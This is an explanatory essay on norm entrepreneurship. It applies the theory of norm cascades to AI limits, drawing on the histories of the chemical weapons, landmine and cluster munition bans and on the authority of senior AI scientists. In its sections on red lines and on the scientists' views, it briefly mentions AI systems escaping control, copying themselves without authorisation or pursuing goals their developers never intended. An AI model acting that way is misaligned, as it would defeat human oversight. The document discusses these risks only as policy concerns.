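# Norm Entrepreneurs Promoting Limits on Advanced AI

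## Norm entrepreneurs and the limits they seek on AI

A norm entrepreneur is a person, organisation or state that works to persuade others to adopt a new norm, a shared standard of how a given kind of actor should behave. Political scientists apply the term to the founder of the Red Cross, suffragists and campaigners against landmines. In artificial intelligence (AI), it fits senior scientists, nonprofits, organisers of open letters, campaign coalitions and several governments, including the United Kingdom's. All of them want some way of building or using AI to become unacceptable, but they differ considerably over which. Some ask governments to prohibit superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Others want a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention.

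Scholars of international relations worked out much of the theory of norm entrepreneurs in the 1990s, before campaigns for limits on AI existed. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defined a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, doctors or soldiers. "Appropriate" implies a moral judgement, so people disapprove when someone breaks a norm, whereas they are only surprised when someone breaks a habit.

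Finnemore and Sikkink distinguished a norm from the behaviour it governs. In the late 1990s the United States kept using landmines in South Korea but took trouble to explain why it had to. Finnemore and Sikkink took these explanations as a sign that the United States recognised an emerging norm against landmines, since without one it would have had nothing to justify. A norm also doesn't have to be good, because the people who promote a norm always think it is right, as slaveholders did about slavery.

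The idea of a moral campaigner who works across borders is a little older. Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, studied how states came to outlaw piracy, slavery, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals. He found that states were motivated partly by practical need, because offenders crossed borders and states could not police them alone or in pairs. People also held convictions about these activities that had nothing to do with political or economic advantage. Nadelmann included humanitarian feeling and conscience among these, along with fear, prejudice, paternalism and "the compulsion to proselytize". He called the people who act on them "transnational moral entrepreneurs", a description that Finnemore and Sikkink thought fit their own cases. Nadelmann also argued that the success of a prohibition depends on how vulnerable the activity is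 to enforcement, as well as on commitment and money.

### What a norm entrepreneur needs

Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Through it he promoted the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink trace armies' current practice of treating medical staff and the wounded as neutrals to Dunant.

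Dunant and his colleagues first had to convince commanders, who regarded captured medical staff and their supplies as spoils of war, that sparing the wounded was compatible with their war aims. New norms always compete with established ones in this way, so much of the work is choosing what to call things. Campaigners against female genital mutilation made little headway while people called the practice "female circumcision", since many societies value male circumcision. They gained supporters after they renamed the practice and campaigned against it as violence against women.

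Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisational platform, a body or network that gives them staff, money, access and standing. Some build one for the purpose; Finnemore and Sikkink mention Greenpeace. Others work inside an existing organisation, whose other business then shapes the norm. At the World Bank, for example, many economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because nobody could quantify enough of the costs and benefits to justify the projects as good economics. Expertise is also a source of influence, and networks of recognised experts with a common policy aim, known as epistemic communities, can themselves act as norm entrepreneurs.

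Norm entrepreneurs also need to persuade an audience with power. This is usually governments, since they make laws and treaties, and an organizational platform is useful for getting information to them and to the media. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that environmental activists have sometimes targeted companies directly instead, as in the campaign against McDonald's clamshell sandwich boxes. AI campaigners, who face a small number of large developers, can do the same.

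Persuasion is the characteristic tool at this stage. Unlike coercion and bargaining, it changes what the other party wants. Suppose a company plans to train a larger model. A government could coerce it by threatening a fine, or bargain with it by offering cheap electricity in return for a delay, but the company would still want what it wanted before. Persuasion has worked only when the company comes to regard the training run as something a responsible developer does not do. Finnemore and Sikkink described this in economic terms as trying to alter the other player's utility function, or ranking of outcomes. They called it "strategic social construction" because the people who do it choose their means by calculation even where their ends are moral.

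Campaigners rely on persuasion partly because they lack other means of influence. The United Nations or the World Bank may have leverage over a weak state, but a network of nonprofits rarely has any over a powerful one. Persuasion works partly through emotion, since the argument is more about whether a practice is good than whether a statement is true. How persuasion succeeds is still poorly understood. Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that their discipline had no good theoretical account of it, which is a considerable gap in a theory that begins with persuasion.

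### Critical states and the tipping point

Promoting a norm does not guarantee that it will spread. Finnemore and Sikkink described a life cycle in which entrepreneurs first persuade a group of leading states to adopt a norm. Those states then get others to adopt it, in a "cascade," and eventually states take the norm for granted and hardly anyone discusses it. The cascade begins after a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm.

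Finnemore and Sikkink's best numbers come from women's suffrage. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations, but after 1930 countries did so without any such pressure. They attribute the later adoptions to states' desire for legitimacy, a sense of belonging and esteem from one another. At this stage, much of the influence on states comes from diplomatic praise and censure, which material sanctions and rewards reinforce.

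Twenty states made up roughly a third of all states in 1930. The sixty states that supported a ban on landmines by May 1997 were also about a third, and many more followed before the end of that year. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore suggested that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them. A third of the United Nations' 193 members today would be about 64 or 65 states. They offered the figure as a tentative hypothesis and admitted that nobody had explained why tipping happens or could predict where it would.

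Counting the states that support a norm is not enough, because some states matter more than others. A critical state is one without whose support a norm cannot achieve its purpose. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them, but France and Britain were, because they produced them. Their decision in mid-1997 to back the treaty may well have helped set off the cascade. Moral stature can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without all of its critical states, as the landmine norm did even though the United States stayed out of the treaty. How far a norm can do without them depends on its purpose. If 65 states with no advanced AI industry agreed never to build superintelligence, the numerical threshold would be met, but no developer would have to change its plans.

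### How campaigners reach a government that will not listen

Norm entrepreneurs seldom work alone. In *Activists Beyond Borders*, Keck and Sikkink described transnational advocacy networks, groups of activists who work together across borders to influence international organisations or the policies of particular states. Their examples range from the anti-slavery movement to human rights campaigns in Latin America.

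On Keck and Sikkink's account, such networks often form when activists are blocked from changing a policy at home, frequently by their own government. The activists turn to international nonprofits, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on whoever is blocking them. The pattern is called a "boomerang" because the pressure goes abroad and comes back. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes it as moving from local to international and back to local. By the same logic, an American nonprofit that failed to persuade Congress could take its case to Brussels or London, hoping that European governments would press Washington.

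*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) covers campaigns that international nonprofits start themselves after being blocked at the international level, and then bring local groups into. Observers tend to assume that an ordinary boomerang campaign represents local interests and answers to local people to some degree. They have less reason to assume this about a campaign that began at a nonprofit's headquarters.

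### A theory built on winners

Critics say that research on norm entrepreneurs has favored campaigns the researchers admire. Wunderlich (2020), in *Rogue States as Norm Entrepreneurs*, argued that scholars had long focused almost entirely on liberal, Western promoters of norms that the scholars themselves thought desirable. She quoted the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel, who complained in 2012 that scholars tended to see norm entrepreneurs "as heroes, always out to make the world a better place". Wunderlich reported that Checkel also wanted research on failures, in which an entrepreneur "works his/her magic and nothing happens". Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, likewise found the field "marred by case selection bias" and proposed studying defenders of the existing order, whom he named antipreneurs, alongside its challengers.

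The criticism seriously weakens the case for the one-third rule. Finnemore and Sikkink supported it with suffrage and landmines, both successful campaigns, so their evidence can't show how many norms reached a third of the world's states and then stalled. They mention one failure in passing, the temperance movement, which many of the suffrage campaigners also organised and which never reached a tipping point. They suggest that norms of equality and of protection from bodily harm spread more easily than a norm against drink.

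Wunderlich examined Iran, which the United States had long labelled a rogue state, and found three Iranian campaigns that had the marks of norm entrepreneurship: for help to victims of chemical weapons, for nuclear disarmament, and for a right to enrich uranium. The third also served Iran's nuclear programme. *Emerging illiberal norms* (2021) reports something similar of Russia and China, which promoted state control of internet content through methods familiar from human rights work, using persuasion and building regional coalitions before they went to international organisations. Wunderlich's *Dedicated to the Good?* distinguishes reformists, who want to adapt existing norms within the present order, from revolutionaries, who want to overthrow it, and does not require good intentions for an actor to count as a norm entrepreneur.

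Self-interest makes norm entrepreneurs harder to judge. Finnemore and Sikkink thought it very difficult to explain most of them without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea, though they allowed that many act on a redefined view of their own interests, as suffragists did. Iran's demand for enrichment rights shows how hard it is to infer a campaign's motive from its outward form. Anyone judging an AI developer that asks for limits on AI has the same difficulty.

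Ambrosetti (2010), in *Beyond the "Norm Entrepreneur" Model*, argued that scholars who start from the entrepreneur come to equate norms with ethical beliefs and look for pressure mainly in public outrage. Sociologists, by contrast, find norms wherever a group expects a practice and punishes those who depart from it. His main case was UN diplomats during the 1994 Rwandan genocide, when the Security Council decided to withdraw most of its peacekeepers two weeks into the killing. Ambrosetti drew on the account of Michael Barnett, who had worked at the American mission, and concluded that after the recent humiliation in Somalia, officials saw intervention, not inaction, as the risk. Those in charge apparently suffered no harm to their careers.

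Ambrosetti called this obedience to the norms of a small professional circle, though a realist would call it careerism. The difference matters because a campaign may win over the public and still fail with the officials who have to act, if their colleagues would think less of them for acting. He pointed to Darfur, about which activists and celebrities campaigned loudly in the 2000s. The American government declared a genocide but changed little in its practice towards Sudan.

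### The limits on AI

Campaigners' demands on AI differ in kind as well as in severity. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In an open letter in March 2023, the institute had asked only for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. PauseAI, a grassroots group, wants governments to impose a pause by treaty.

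Under coordinated pacing, developers would slow down together without halting, so that none falls behind by being careful. Red lines forbid particular uses or behaviours, such as giving AI control over nuclear weapons or letting a system copy itself without authorisation, but don't limit the general pace of development. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on a set of them. Mandatory testing requires developers to check their systems for dangers but doesn't otherwise restrict what they build, and incident reporting requires them to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Nonprofits including Encode in the United States and The Future Society, which works in Brussels among other places, lobby for such requirements. The main campaigners on weapons are Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nonprofits, and the Red Cross, with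 Austria prominent among the states.

| Limit | Main proponents | Addressee | Law or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Future of Life Institute; many senior scientists | Governments | Law, with international agreement |
| Pause in training more capable models | Future of Life Institute (2023); PauseAI | Companies in the 2023 letter; governments for PauseAI | Voluntary in the letter, with a government moratorium as fallback; treaty for PauseAI |
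| Coordinated pacing | Some heads of AI companies; some safety researchers | Rival companies; governments | Voluntary among companies; agreement between states in wider versions |
| Specific red lines | Organisers and signatories of the Global Call | Governments | International agreement with enforcement |
| Mandatory testing and incident reporting | Encode; The Future Society; other policy nonprofits | Legislatures and regulators | Law |
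| Rules on autonomous weapons | Stop Killer Robots; the Red Cross; Austria and other states | States, through the United Nations and arms control talks | Treaty that bans some weapons and restricts others |

The entries in the last column can change, since voluntary norms can become law. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) described social norms as a flexible counterpart to written law, useful where no regulation exists yet. They also considered this flexibility a weakness, because some states engage in "norm signalling", publicly adhering to a norm for the sake of reputation while behaving as before. They argued that a norm can spread only if key states find it compatible with their interests and values, outsiders can check compliance, and there is some means of enforcement. Secrecy makes compliance hard to check in military AI,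 though they did not think this obstacle insurmountable.

The critical states also differ from row to row. Most of the companies that build the most capable models are American or Chinese, so a prohibition, a pause or coordinated pacing would achieve little without the United States and China. Many more countries can build or buy autonomous weapons, so supporters of a treaty on those weapons have to win over more governments.

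## How chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions were banned

Governments have banned weapons with and without the support of critical states. The ban on chemical weapons took almost a century to complete, and the United States and the Soviet Union did much to shape its final form. Nonprofits and mostly small and middle-sized states secured the landmine treaty about five years after their campaign began, although the United States, Russia and China did not join.

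### Gas, from The Hague to Geneva

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates agreed not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army yet had such shells, and the political scientist Richard Price thought this was a large part of the reason they agreed. Price (2013) wrote in *The World's Red Line* that the delegates wanted something to show for a grand conference, and that a weapon nobody owned was easy to give up. The American delegation still refused. One of its members noticed that others attached some "odium" to this position, which Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, took as a tentative sign of a new norm.

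In April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Because the gas did not come from shells, Germany could claim to have obeyed the letter of the declaration. Britain and France soon used gas too, and by 1918 both sides fired gas shells routinely. Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, described how both sides first endured gas and eventually embraced it, though with distaste. Not all veterans thought gas was worse than other weapons. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart, himself a gas casualty, later recommended it as more humane than conventional arms, and the American Legion said much the same in 1926.

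Price nevertheless saw that people judged gas differently. They condemned other weapons for certain uses, such as against civilians or the shipwrecked, but they argued about gas even when its victims were soldiers. He attributed this largely to the 1899 declaration, which had made gas a political issue before anyone used it on a large scale. If he is right, the declaration made it harder for gas to become an ordinary weapon, even though it failed in its first major war.

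The Geneva Protocol of 1925 extended the ban to any use of poison gas in war. Its supporters feared gas attacks on cities, and Price suspected that this fear was stronger because so few civilians had experienced one. The protocol did not forbid states to make or store gas. Most members reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so in practice they had promised only not to use it first. The US chemical industry and the army's Chemical Warfare Service campaigned against ratification, and the United States did not join until 1975.

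### The argument that gas was a poor weapon

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, but neither the Allies nor the Axis used it on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. One explanation is that governments ban only weapons they can do without. M. W. Royse, whom Price quotes, wrote in 1928 that rules restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Gas depends on the wind, masks protect against much of it, and an army needs a lot of transport to use it in quantity. On this view, the treaties merely recorded a choice that armies had already made for their own reasons.

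Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, replied that armies had never made that choice. Militaries judged gas useful on many occasions. During the Second World War the American general Alden Waitt called it the most promising weapon against Japanese cave defences. Price and Tannenwald argued that the United States did not need to fear retaliation in kind there, yet it still did not use gas. France did not use gas in Algeria, and the United States used no lethal gas in Vietnam, though it did use tear gas and defoliants.

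Fear of retaliation mattered in Europe, and Price accepted that it largely restrained Hitler. Price and Tannenwald asked why this fear was stronger for gas than for incendiary bombing, which both sides carried out knowing the enemy would do the same. They answered that law and public revulsion had already set gas apart from other weapons. They argued that the same opposition had kept armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon, leaving them poorly prepared to use it when war came. Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, attributed this lack of preparation more to the armed forces' organisational culture.

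The taboo did not stop General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, from proposing in 1945 to use gas against the Japanese. Dolan (2013) argued in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that leaders become ready to break a weapons taboo when it conflicts with another strong norm. Price conceded that timing helped the taboo hold. President Roosevelt had detested gas, while Harry Truman apparently did not, and Price wondered what would have happened if the island fighting had lasted another year or two.

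The low-utility view best explains the cases in which states did use gas. Ethiopian and Chinese soldiers had little protection and could not retaliate in kind, so gas was effective and safe for the attacker. The view does not explain as well the many wars in which a well-armed state faced a similarly vulnerable opponent and did not use its gas. The usefulness of gas probably determined how much military advantage an army gave up by not using it, and the norm determined whether the army was willing to give up that advantage.

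Restraint also set a precedent, whatever the motives behind it. When American senators discussed Iraq's use of gas decades later, one argument was that even Hitler had not used it, though nobody in the room knew why he hadn't.

### Iraq's gas attacks and the convention of 1993

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja. The Geneva Protocol provided no inspectors and no penalties. The Reagan administration, which favoured Iraq in the war, largely played the attacks down. Iraq denied them even as evidence accumulated. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price said that these denials helped in a curious way to mark gas as aberrant.

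The war did add urgency to negotiations in Geneva on a complete ban. In 1984 the United States had proposed inspections of any suspected site at short notice. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, but it accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials then began to worry more about their own secrets. The negotiators settled on "managed access", which lets a state cover equipment or restrict inspectors' movements if it makes every reasonable effort to address their concerns in another way. In 1990 the superpowers agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. The following year President George H. W. Bush gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and dropped a plan to keep a small American reserve until every state with chemical weapons had joined the ban.

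Commercial plants were harder to deal with than arsenals because they handle many of the same substances for peaceful purposes. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. American chemical companies, whose predecessors had fought the Geneva Protocol, helped design the convention's checks. Their trade association advised negotiators on how inspectors could verify what a plant was making without learning its trade secrets, and companies opened working plants for trial inspections. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, with the tightest controls on those that have almost no peaceful use.

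Chemical companies had commercial reasons to support the ban. Western firms had sold Iraq equipment and ingredients for chemical weapons, which embarrassed the industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricted trade in certain chemicals with states outside it, so American producers stood to lose exports if the Senate rejected it. They lobbied for ratification, and the Senate consented in 1997.

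The convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons. It obliges members to destroy their stocks and gives a permanent organisation in The Hague the power to carry out inspections. By 2013, Price counted only six states outside it. In 2023, inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

Price thought revulsion explained only part of this success. In 1899 people feared gas as a future weapon of the powerful, but by the 1980s it had become a cheap deterrent for weaker states. Several Middle Eastern governments said they would keep their chemical weapons until Israel gave up its suspected nuclear weapons. The great powers rejected this bargain. They had nuclear weapons, and a ban on gas would deprive weaker opponents of a substitute.

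### How the landmine campaign worked

In October 1992, six nonprofits, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Antipersonnel mines were then standard equipment in most armies. The mines stayed in the ground after wars ended, and many of the people who stepped on them were farmers, herders and children.

Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) explained how the campaign against landmines persuaded governments to give up a weapon they already owned and used. Campaigners first had to show that there was a problem. Red Cross surgeons had treated mine victims in Afghanistan, Cambodia and elsewhere, and from the early 1990s they published what they saw. Robin Coupland, one of these surgeons, described how a buried mine tears off a foot and drives soil, grass and pieces of shoe deep into the leg, so survivors often need several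 operations and lose more of the limb. Armies kept no comparable records of what happened to civilians after the troops left, so the surgeons and mine-clearers became the main experts on the subject.

The campaign also grew quickly, to more than a thousand organisations in about sixty countries by 1997. Local groups pressed their own governments, and the network let them cite national bans and export moratoriums that other countries had already adopted.

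Price described another method, "grafting", which means attaching a new norm to an established one. Campaigners argued that because soldiers and children alike can set off a mine, mines violate the old rule that armies must distinguish between soldiers and civilians. They also compared mines to poison gas, which governments already considered unacceptable even when it was militarily useful. They could then present a ban as something existing principles required.

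The title of Price's article refers to a reversal of the burden of proof. Normally someone who wants to ban a weapon has to show that armies can manage without it, but the campaigners demanded that armies show why mines were worth the harm. Serving and retired officers endorsed a 1996 Red Cross review of past wars, which found little evidence that mines had made a decisive difference. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

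These officers complicate Price's account a little. If mines really had little value to a modern army, the campaign had an easier task than its moral language suggests. It failed to persuade most of the governments that considered mines essential, notably those with long land borders to defend.

### Lasers and landmines at one conference

In autumn 1995, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Vienna. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members, now 128, decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. At the Vienna conference they banned blinding lasers but could not agree on landmines.

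Several countries, including the United States and China, were developing lasers that could damage eyesight from a distance. The Red Cross had held meetings of eye specialists, lawyers and officers about them since 1989, and Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes in 1995. Shortly before the conference, the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind. In October, delegates adopted a protocol that prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

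Agreement was possible because very few soldiers relied on blinding lasers. No army had to destroy large stocks or change its war plans, and commanders could easily imagine their own pilots and infantry as victims. The ban was also narrow, and still allowed range-finders, target designators and lasers aimed at enemy sensors, although these can blind people by accident. States have kept to the protocol fairly well, but it required so little of them that nobody can say how many blinding weapons they would have built without it.

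Mines, by contrast, were already in the arsenals and plans of dozens of armies. The talks broke down in Vienna and resumed in Geneva, where in May 1996 the members agreed only to tighten the existing rules. Armies could keep using antipersonnel mines if mine-clearers could detect them and if those scattered from a distance self-destructed.

### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

Governments that wanted more than this met in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. His proposal moved the negotiations out of the CCW, and only governments that had declared their support for a ban could take full part. Austria drafted a text, and the campaign's members advised throughout.

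The final negotiations on the landmine treaty took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for Korea and a delay in the treaty's main obligations. The other states refused, and the United States did not sign. If the talks had required consensus, it could have insisted on these terms or blocked the treaty. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

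A decade later, Norway repeated the procedure for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 left many unexploded bomblets in villages and fields. When the CCW's members declined to negotiate a ban that November, Norway invited interested governments to Oslo. In February 2007, forty-six of them committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008.

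The campaigners, now organised as the Cluster Munition Coalition, again put the burden of proof on the users. Some governments hoped to exempt newer bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism, which were supposed to fail less than 1 per cent of the time. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, and its partners examined strike sites in Lebanon and estimated that one such model failed about 10 per cent of the time. Britain had wanted to keep that model but gave way during the final talks in Dublin in May 2008. Ninety-four states signed the treaty that December.

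The mine-clearance charity MAG describes the cluster munitions treaty as inspired by the landmine ban, and diplomats now call the approach behind both humanitarian disarmament. It seeks to ban weapons because of the harm they do to people, usually through alliances of nonprofits and willing states. In the Dublin talks on cluster munitions, allies of the United States obtained an important concession that allows members to take part in joint military operations with states that still use the weapons.

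### What the bans did to states outside them

Both treaties influenced some governments that never joined. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and made almost no use of them for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991. It also stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, but Textron, its last manufacturer of these weapons, stopped making them in 2016, citing the political climate and falling orders. Such pressure has had little effect on Russia, which has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine since 2022.

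American restraint has also weakened. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in late 2024. The Trump administration reversed earlier limits on landmines in 2025, according to the Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The Monitor also cited visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover, in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026.

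The chemical ban has much wider membership, but members have broken it. After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, Syria joined the convention under the threat of American air strikes. In *taboo or not taboo 2*, Price (2013) thought the attack was reinforcing the taboo, since both sides denied responsibility and the outcry was widespread. International investigators later attributed further gas attacks to the Syrian government, including one with sarin in 2017. The stigma survived insofar as the government kept denying the attacks, but it did not prevent them.

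### Withdrawals since 2025

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. It cited the threat from Russia and said it could not risk giving up weapons its enemy would use. By the end of that summer, five members of the landmine treaty had given notice that they were leaving, its first withdrawals. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) gives the dates of these notices, and each departure took effect six months later.

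| State | Notice | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five cited the security situation in their region after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They border Russia or its ally Belarus. Finland and Poland had been among the last European countries to join the treaty, in 2012. Their governments argued that mines would slow an invasion and that it made no sense to forgo a weapon Russia used freely. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028.

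The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, disputes the military case. She pointed out in The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* that much of the fighting in Ukraine now involves drones, which mines don't stop, and said the governments wanted to show voters they were doing something. But drones don't hold ground, and an army that expects infantry to cross its border may still see a use for mines.

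Ukraine could not leave in the same way because the landmine treaty does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict. Instead, Kyiv announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations until the war ends. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful because the treaty's prohibitions also apply in wartime, and several treaty members have formally objected. The Landmine Monitor has since reported that Ukraine uses and produces antipersonnel mines, some of them 3D-printed.

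Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. About half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. The withdrawals from it do not explain the increase, because none took effect before 27 December.

The withdrawals may do more damage to the norm than secret violations would. Iraq and Syria implicitly conceded that using gas was unacceptable when they denied doing it. Poland and Finland are rearming openly and describe mines as a legitimate means of defence. Other governments have not followed them so far. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict. The treaty had 162 members in November 2026, four fewer than a year earlier.

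## Senior AI scientists and the basis of their authority

The best known senior AI scientists who ask for limits are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in Canada, Stuart Russell in the United States, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang in China. None of them can reward or punish a government, so they depend on moral authority. People heed them because they seem knowledgeable, disinterested or right. The surgeons who helped discredit landmines could describe wounds they had treated, but these scientists are mostly warning of harm that has not yet happened, so their audience has to take more on trust.

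### Achievement, prizes and disinterest

Hinton and Bengio helped develop the methods behind today's AI. For decades they worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections, while much of the field thought the approach had little future. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Journalists usually mention such credentials. When more than 200 prominent people called for red lines on AI in September 2025, eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* introduced Bengio as the most-cited living scientist and Hinton as a Nobel laureate who had left Google to speak openly about AI's dangers.

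Prizes are an imperfect guide to who understands the risk. Yao won his Turing Award for the theory of computation, including work on cryptography. Fortune (2024) described him as the mentor of some of China's most successful technology entrepreneurs, which may give him as much influence in Beijing as the prize does. Russell, who has no Turing Award, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and has worked for years on how people could keep control of very capable machines, which is more relevant to the risk than most prize-winning research.

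People also tend to believe someone who speaks against his own interest. Hinton left Google in May 2023, after a decade there, and said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He gave up fairly little by leaving, since he was 75 and also gave his age as a reason for retiring. But he had no obvious grievance against Google, which he said had acted responsibly. Bengio has spent most of his career at a university. He now runs LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI, so he has some stake in people taking the danger seriously.

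Agreement between scientists from rival countries can't be dismissed as easily as a proposal from one side. American and Chinese officials may each suspect that the other country's proposal to slow AI is a ruse, but this is harder to believe when experts from both countries sign the same text. PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) lists Bengio and Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who had briefed the UN Security Council, among the signatories of a letter asking for global limits on the computation used to train a model. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because organisers invite people who are likely to agree. Outsiders also can't easily tell how far Chinese scientists speak for their government, or how freely they could contradict it.

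### Do AI scientists form an epistemic community?

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of epistemic communities in a 1992 article in *International Organization*. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that motivate them to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Haas meant this definition to exclude ordinary professions, whose members may share methods but want different policies, and interest groups, whose members may want the same policy without sharing beliefs about what causes the problem.

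The scientists who sign warnings about AI have recognised expertise and a shared aim of keeping people safe and in control. Most also think a capable enough system could pursue goals its developers never intended, and that competition pushes companies to release systems too early. Many other AI researchers find these views much less convincing.

Standards of evidence are the weakest point in the authority of senior AI scientists. AI researchers have no accepted experiment that shows how likely a future system is to escape control, whereas atmospheric chemists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere and study in a laboratory how it destroys ozone. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposed a code of eight principles, including transparency, adversarial testing and audits of uncertainty. Such a code would be less necessary if researchers already agreed on what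 counts as proof.

Researchers also disagree about whether they should make predictions at all. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) attributes academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising more than it could deliver. The paper's academic author thinks much less speculation is necessary now, because it is hard to name a task that researchers are sure AI won't do soon. He writes that some colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet seem to live as before.

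The policy proposals have also shifted. Since 2023, Bengio has signed calls for a treaty with computing limits, red lines, a prohibition on superintelligence, and rules on containing dangerous models. Signatories sometimes interpret the same text differently. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition until certain conditions are met, but Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

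A few dozen scientists who meet and draft statements together therefore come close to Haas's definition, but AI researchers as a whole do not.

Experts can shape policy without winning over their whole profession. Emanuel Adler, writing in the same journal issue as Haas, traced nuclear arms control to a group of American physicists, economists and strategists around 1960. They argued that the superpowers, even if they remained enemies, could make war less likely by limiting the weapons that tempted either side to strike first. Some joined the Kennedy administration. Others made the case to Soviet scientists, notably at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from both blocs. Adler thought this work helped prepare for the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Physicists remained divided, and Edward Teller, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, campaigned against a ban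 on nuclear tests. The arms controllers' influence probably came more from their access to officials than from agreement among physicists.

Molecular biologists had more direct control over their field than senior AI scientists have over theirs. In 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and most agreed to resume the work under containment that matched the estimated danger. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded. Most of the people asking for restraint at Asilomar did such experiments themselves, and few companies were involved yet. Hinton and Bengio can't suspend the training of a frontier model, because companies make that decision.

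### Assessment without recommendations

Scientists can describe the evidence to governments and leave policy decisions to them. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio, at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers what the most capable general-purpose systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and governments might manage those risks. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The report's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

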